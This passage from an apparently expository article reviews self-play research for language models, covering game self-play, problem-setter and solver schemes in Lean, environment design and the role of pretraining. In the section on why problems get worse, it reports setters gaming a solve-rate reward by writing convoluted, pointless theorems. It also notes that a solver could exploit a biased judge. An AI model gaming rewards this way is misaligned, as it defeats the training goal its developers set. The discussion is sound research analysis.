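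SPIRAL also tested whether the opponents had to improve. Training against an opponent that moved at random made the model collapse. Training against a fixed language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, helped at first and then stopped helping, as the trained model learned to exploit its opponent and its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%. The self-play model always won 51–52% of its games against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier. A model that had stopped learning would also win about half its games against its recent self, so this steady rate is not convincing evidence of continued learning, although the paper interprets it that way. The higher test scores are better evidence that self-play worked.

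### One model sets problems for another

In the other main form of self-play, a problem-setter writes tasks and a solver attempts them. The two can be separate models or the same model with different prompts. The setter earns a reward for tasks of the right difficulty, measured by how often the solver succeeds.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, used this method to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. If *s* is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed on a problem, their solve-rate reward is

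*R* = 1 − *s*,

except that the setter gets nothing for a problem the solver never solves, or for one whose solve rate is among the highest 30% of the batch. For example, suppose the setter writes ten problems and the solver tries each of them eight times.

| Number of problems | Successes out of 8 | Solve rate | Setter's reward for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 (too hard) |
| 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
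| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 7 or 8 | 0.875 or 1 | 0 (too easy) |

The solver then trains on its correct proofs, but only for problems with a solve rate of 0.5 or less. In this round, the three hardest solvable problems yield one, two and four such proofs, seven in total. The setter becomes more likely to write problems like the one the solver proved once. If the solver can prove similar problems six times out of eight in a later round, their reward drops from 0.875 to 0.25 or zero, and the setter has to write different problems.

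AlphaStar's league could choose only among players it already had, whereas a setter can write a problem that nobody has written before.

Three systems from 2025 use versions of this scheme. In Absolute Zero, one model both writes and solves short coding tasks. R-Zero starts two separate models from the same base model and trains one to challenge the other. Both papers have "zero data" in their titles, meaning people supplied no training problems. The models had still been pretrained on human text.

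According to *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a setter that knows only what the solver knows can't pose challenges beyond that knowledge, and the pair tends to amplify its own errors. SPICE, the third system, addresses this by having the setter draw its questions from a collection of documents, so it relies on a continuing supply of human text in addition to what the model learned in pretraining.

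### Why the problems get worse

A solve-rate reward measures only how hard a problem is for the solver. A problem can be hard because it requires a useful new idea, or because it is long, convoluted and pointless. If the solver succeeds once in eight attempts, the setter receives a reward of 0.875 in either case.

In long runs, setters learn to write pointless problems. Bailey and colleagues found that when the reward depended only on solve rate, over 80% of the setter's theorems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with under 10% of the real problems the team wanted to solve. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver could prove more of these problems than before, which gave it more material to train on but did not help it with the real ones.

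They made two changes to prevent this. First, they showed the setter a real problem that the solver had not yet solved and asked for a simpler, related one. Second, they added a Guide, a frozen copy of the starting model that scores each new problem between 0 and 1 for relevance and clarity. The setter's reward is the solve-rate reward multiplied by the Guide's score. If the Guide gives a convoluted problem 0.2 and a clean one 0.9, and the solver proves each once in eight attempts, the setter's rewards are 0.175 and 0.79.

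The method ran for 200 rounds on 3,323 theorems. Judging by curves fitted to the results, its solve rate levelled off about 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems. By the end, the model, which has 7 billion weights, had solved more of the theorems than a related model with 671 billion weights solved in four attempts at each. That comparison favors the smaller model because it had by then produced 6.3 million attempted proofs, all of them on those theorems or on problems derived from them.

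The Guide contributed little. The fitted curve levels off at 67.1% of theorems solved with it and 65.5% without it. Refitting the curve to different parts of the data moved the estimate by up to 1.1 percentage points, so the difference is only slightly larger than this variation, although the version with the Guide was ahead throughout training. Showing the setter unsolved theorems mattered much more. When the researchers removed both changes, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

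The method also did not remove the plateau. If the fitted curve is right, about a third of the theorems would stay unsolved however long training continued. Some of these may be unprovable because of translation errors, since a program translated them into Lean and another language model checked the translations. But Bailey and colleagues expect that a frozen Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because what counts as a useful stepping stone changes as the solver improves.

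Two of their other experiments show how easily the process stalls. In one, they froze the setter and trained only the solver. This still beat ordinary reinforcement learning, but the number of useful problems fell as the solver mastered everything the setter was likely to write. A frozen setter is in effect a static environment, so this is fairly direct evidence that a model can run out of things to learn in one.

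In the other, they trained the solver with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, and it soon lost nearly all variety in its answers. It then proved each problem either every time or never, so the setter received no reward and couldn't learn. Sokota and colleagues had a similar difficulty in Stratego.

All of these solve rates are for theorems that the model practised on, so they are evidence about skill and not about breadth.

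### Gains that shrink with every round

Some researchers use "self-play" for a method with no problem-setter at all. The model gets a fixed set of questions with expert answers, and in each round it learns to prefer the expert's answer to the one that its own previous version gave. The objective compares two quantities:

β log (π(*y* | *x*) / π_old(*y* | *x*)) − β log (π(*y*′ | *x*) / π_old(*y*′ | *x*)),

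where *x* is the question, *y* the expert's answer, *y*′ the old model's answer, and β a constant. Training raises this difference by making the expert's answer more likely than it was and the model's own answer less likely.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* that this kind of self-play is imitation learning, and their analysis makes its limit clear. Although the opponent changes every round, the model is always trained to match the expert's answers. Once it answers just as the expert does, *y* and *y*′ come from the same distribution, and there is no basis for preferring one to the other.

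They trained three models for three rounds with an improved version of the method. Averaging their four test scores gives the following:

| Model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.4 | 65.1 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 74.0 |

Each model gained less in every round than in the one before. Three rounds are too few to tell whether the gains were about to stop or would have continued slowly. Slow progress would be consistent with the theory. Under idealized assumptions, Li and colleagues prove a bound on the distance from equilibrium that shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

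Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example of a plateau in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*. They trained models repeatedly on the models' own answers to mathematics questions, with nothing to indicate which answers were correct. By the third round, the average score of a model with 1.5 billion weights had risen from 37.1 to 40.3, and that of a model with 7 billion from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds helped very little or made the models worse, probably because the models were also training on their mistakes, which accumulated.

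Self-play can keep producing gains for more than three rounds. The theorem prover of Bailey and colleagues kept solving new problems for 200 rounds, although the amount of training in a round differs between studies. Lean rejects every wrong proof, so the model never trained on a wrong proof that had been marked correct. This reliable checking probably explains much of the difference.

Yu and colleagues surveyed research on self-play in language models and found it concentrated in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can verify the answer. For essays and scientific hypotheses, which lack a reliable checker, another language model usually acts as judge. The researchers tested such judges on 150 cases designed to catch a preference for longer, better-formatted or more confident answers. One model, DeepSeek-V3.2, picked the better answer only 36% of the time. Explicit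 marking criteria raised this to 75%, but a solver that trains against this judge for weeks would have plenty of opportunity to find the cases it gets wrong. For now, self-play can broaden a model's skills mainly in subjects where answers are easy to check.

### Environments written during training

The SPADE system replaces single problems with whole environments. One language model acts as both designer and agent. The designer writes a small Python program that defines a game or a set of simulated tools, including the rules, the reward and a way to check success. The agent then tries to succeed in that environment, often over many turns.

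The designer also writes a hint for each environment, and part of its reward is

*r* = (agent's average reward with the hint) − (agent's average reward without it).

In one generated task about audio settings, the agent averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, so *r* was 0.35. This measure adapts the regret used in unsupervised environment design, with a hint in place of the second student, so impossible tasks and mastered ones again score zero. The hint-based score makes up 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depends on difficulty and is highest when the agent wins 40–60% of the time.

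The SPADE team compared the system with training on two fixed sets of environments for the same number of steps. The same base model wrote one set before training began. The other, RLVE, has 400 human-built environments with adjustable difficulty. The table shows average scores on eight tests not used in training.

| Base model | Before | Fixed set written by the model | Fixed set built by people | SPADE |
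|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

SPADE has the highest average for all three models, but the gains varied between tests. The largest model gained an average of 13 points on the four tests made up of generated puzzles that resemble the training games, and about 3 on the other four, which cover competition mathematics, science and programming. The two smaller models did better in competition mathematics with the human-built set than with SPADE.

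Gains on tests of tool use also shrank as the tasks became less like SPADE's generated environments. The largest model gained 13.9 points on the most similar test, and 5.7 and 3.6 points on two others. The walking agents that struggled with stairs showed the same pattern.

It is still uncertain whether SPADE keeps improving an agent for longer than fixed environments do, because every run stopped after 400 steps. Encouragingly, the share of new environments that the agent won between 20% and 80% of the time rose to roughly a third during training, so the designer was still supplying useful environments at the end. A higher score after 400 steps shows that agents learn more from SPADE in that time, but not that they had learned all they could from the fixed sets, or that they would keep learning from SPADE for 4,000 steps.

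In principle, a designer that writes Python can produce any environment a computer can run, so it isn't confined to a single game as AlphaStar was. In practice, it tends to repeat itself, so the SPADE team gave it passages from 15,000 documents on mathematics and science, or on programming for the tool-use tasks. By their measure of diversity, a hundred environments written with these documents contained the equivalent of 68 distinct ones, compared with 4 without them. An untrained designer with the documents did just as well, at 70. Training the designer improved the difficulty of the environments, but their variety came almost entirely from human text.

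### How much came from pretraining

The strongest reason to suspect that the gains depend on pretraining is that the games contain so little. Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 34.0 to 43.4 after practising only Kuhn poker, and adding the other two games raised its score only to 44.5. Kuhn poker is played with three cards and could not teach a model algebra or chemistry, so the knowledge the model used in those tests must have come from elsewhere. At most, the model learned from the game how to use that knowledge better.

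SPIRAL proposes that it did this. The researchers had GPT-4.1 look for patterns of reasoning in the models' games and in their solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, the models worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, which makes sense, since most mathematics problems don't call for it. These results fit the idea that habits carried over from the games, but they could also fit a simpler explanation, that training got the models to write out their reasoning properly and the same habits then appeared everywhere.

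Results for other starting models favour the simpler explanation. The three base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, gained 8 to 10.5 points. The Llama model, which had that training, gained 2.0 points, and the DeepSeek model, which had already trained specifically on reasoning, gained 1.4. If the games taught new reasoning skills, one might expect the weak Llama model to gain at least as much as the others, because it had the most to learn.

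The base model's results in the games support the same conclusion. Before training, it won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, whereas a program that moved at random won 24.5%. At Pig Dice, it won 0.2%. After practising any one of the three training games, which did not include Pig Dice, it won at least 97.6% at Pig Dice. The ordinary instruction-tuned version of the model also won 97.6%. Practising tic-tac-toe would not teach a model that much about a dice game, so the base model was probably failing to give its moves in a usable form, which almost any training in playing games would have fixed.

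However, drawing out existing abilities can't be the whole explanation, or at least it is harder than it sounds. SPIRAL considers the possibility of "spurious rewards", which carry no information about good play but might still strengthen useful habits that a base model already has. Training against a random opponent partly tested this, because the model won often with little skill, and it produced no improvement. Fixed opponents and imitation of expert games also helped less than self-play, so the quality of the practice mattered. A stricter test would keep the self-play opponents but choose each winner by coin toss. If mathematics scores still rose, the games' results could not have been the cause.

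Self-play improved the DeepSeek model by only 1.4 points, but the gain is interesting because imitating games made the same model worse. A model with so much earlier training in reasoning should also have few unused abilities left to draw out. The result needs repeating before anyone draws strong conclusions from it.

Pretraining also influences the models that set the problems. When Yu and colleagues asked several models to invent questions without any examples, each model produced its own range. The most varied set, from DeepSeek-V4, contained the equivalent of 12 distinct kinds of question. When the prompts drew on an existing human dataset, the figure rose to 29. A model that writes its own curriculum from "zero data" therefore still draws on its pretraining data, much as AlphaStar's early strategies came from human replays.

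Broad knowledge has not made language models good at StarCraft. In October 2026, McPheeters ran a contest (*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, 2026) in which nine leading models had an hour per attempt to write a program that plays StarCraft: Brood War. GPT-6 Astra won the contest, but its programs won only 7% of their games against the three strongest human-written ones. In Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench*, models played the game directly, and none got beyond beginner level in 171 matches.

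The cleanest way to separate the effects of self-play from those of pretraining would be to train a small network from scratch on the same text games and give it the same tests. It would almost certainly fail, since it would never have seen an equation and might not be able to read the questions. A fairer test would compare how quickly two small networks learn mathematics when only one has first learned the games. The closest existing work may be a 2024 project by Poesia and colleagues, which Bailey and colleagues describe as an agent that builds up mathematics from scratch, starting only with axioms. Such an agent can make its discoveries without human text, but it practises only mathematics.
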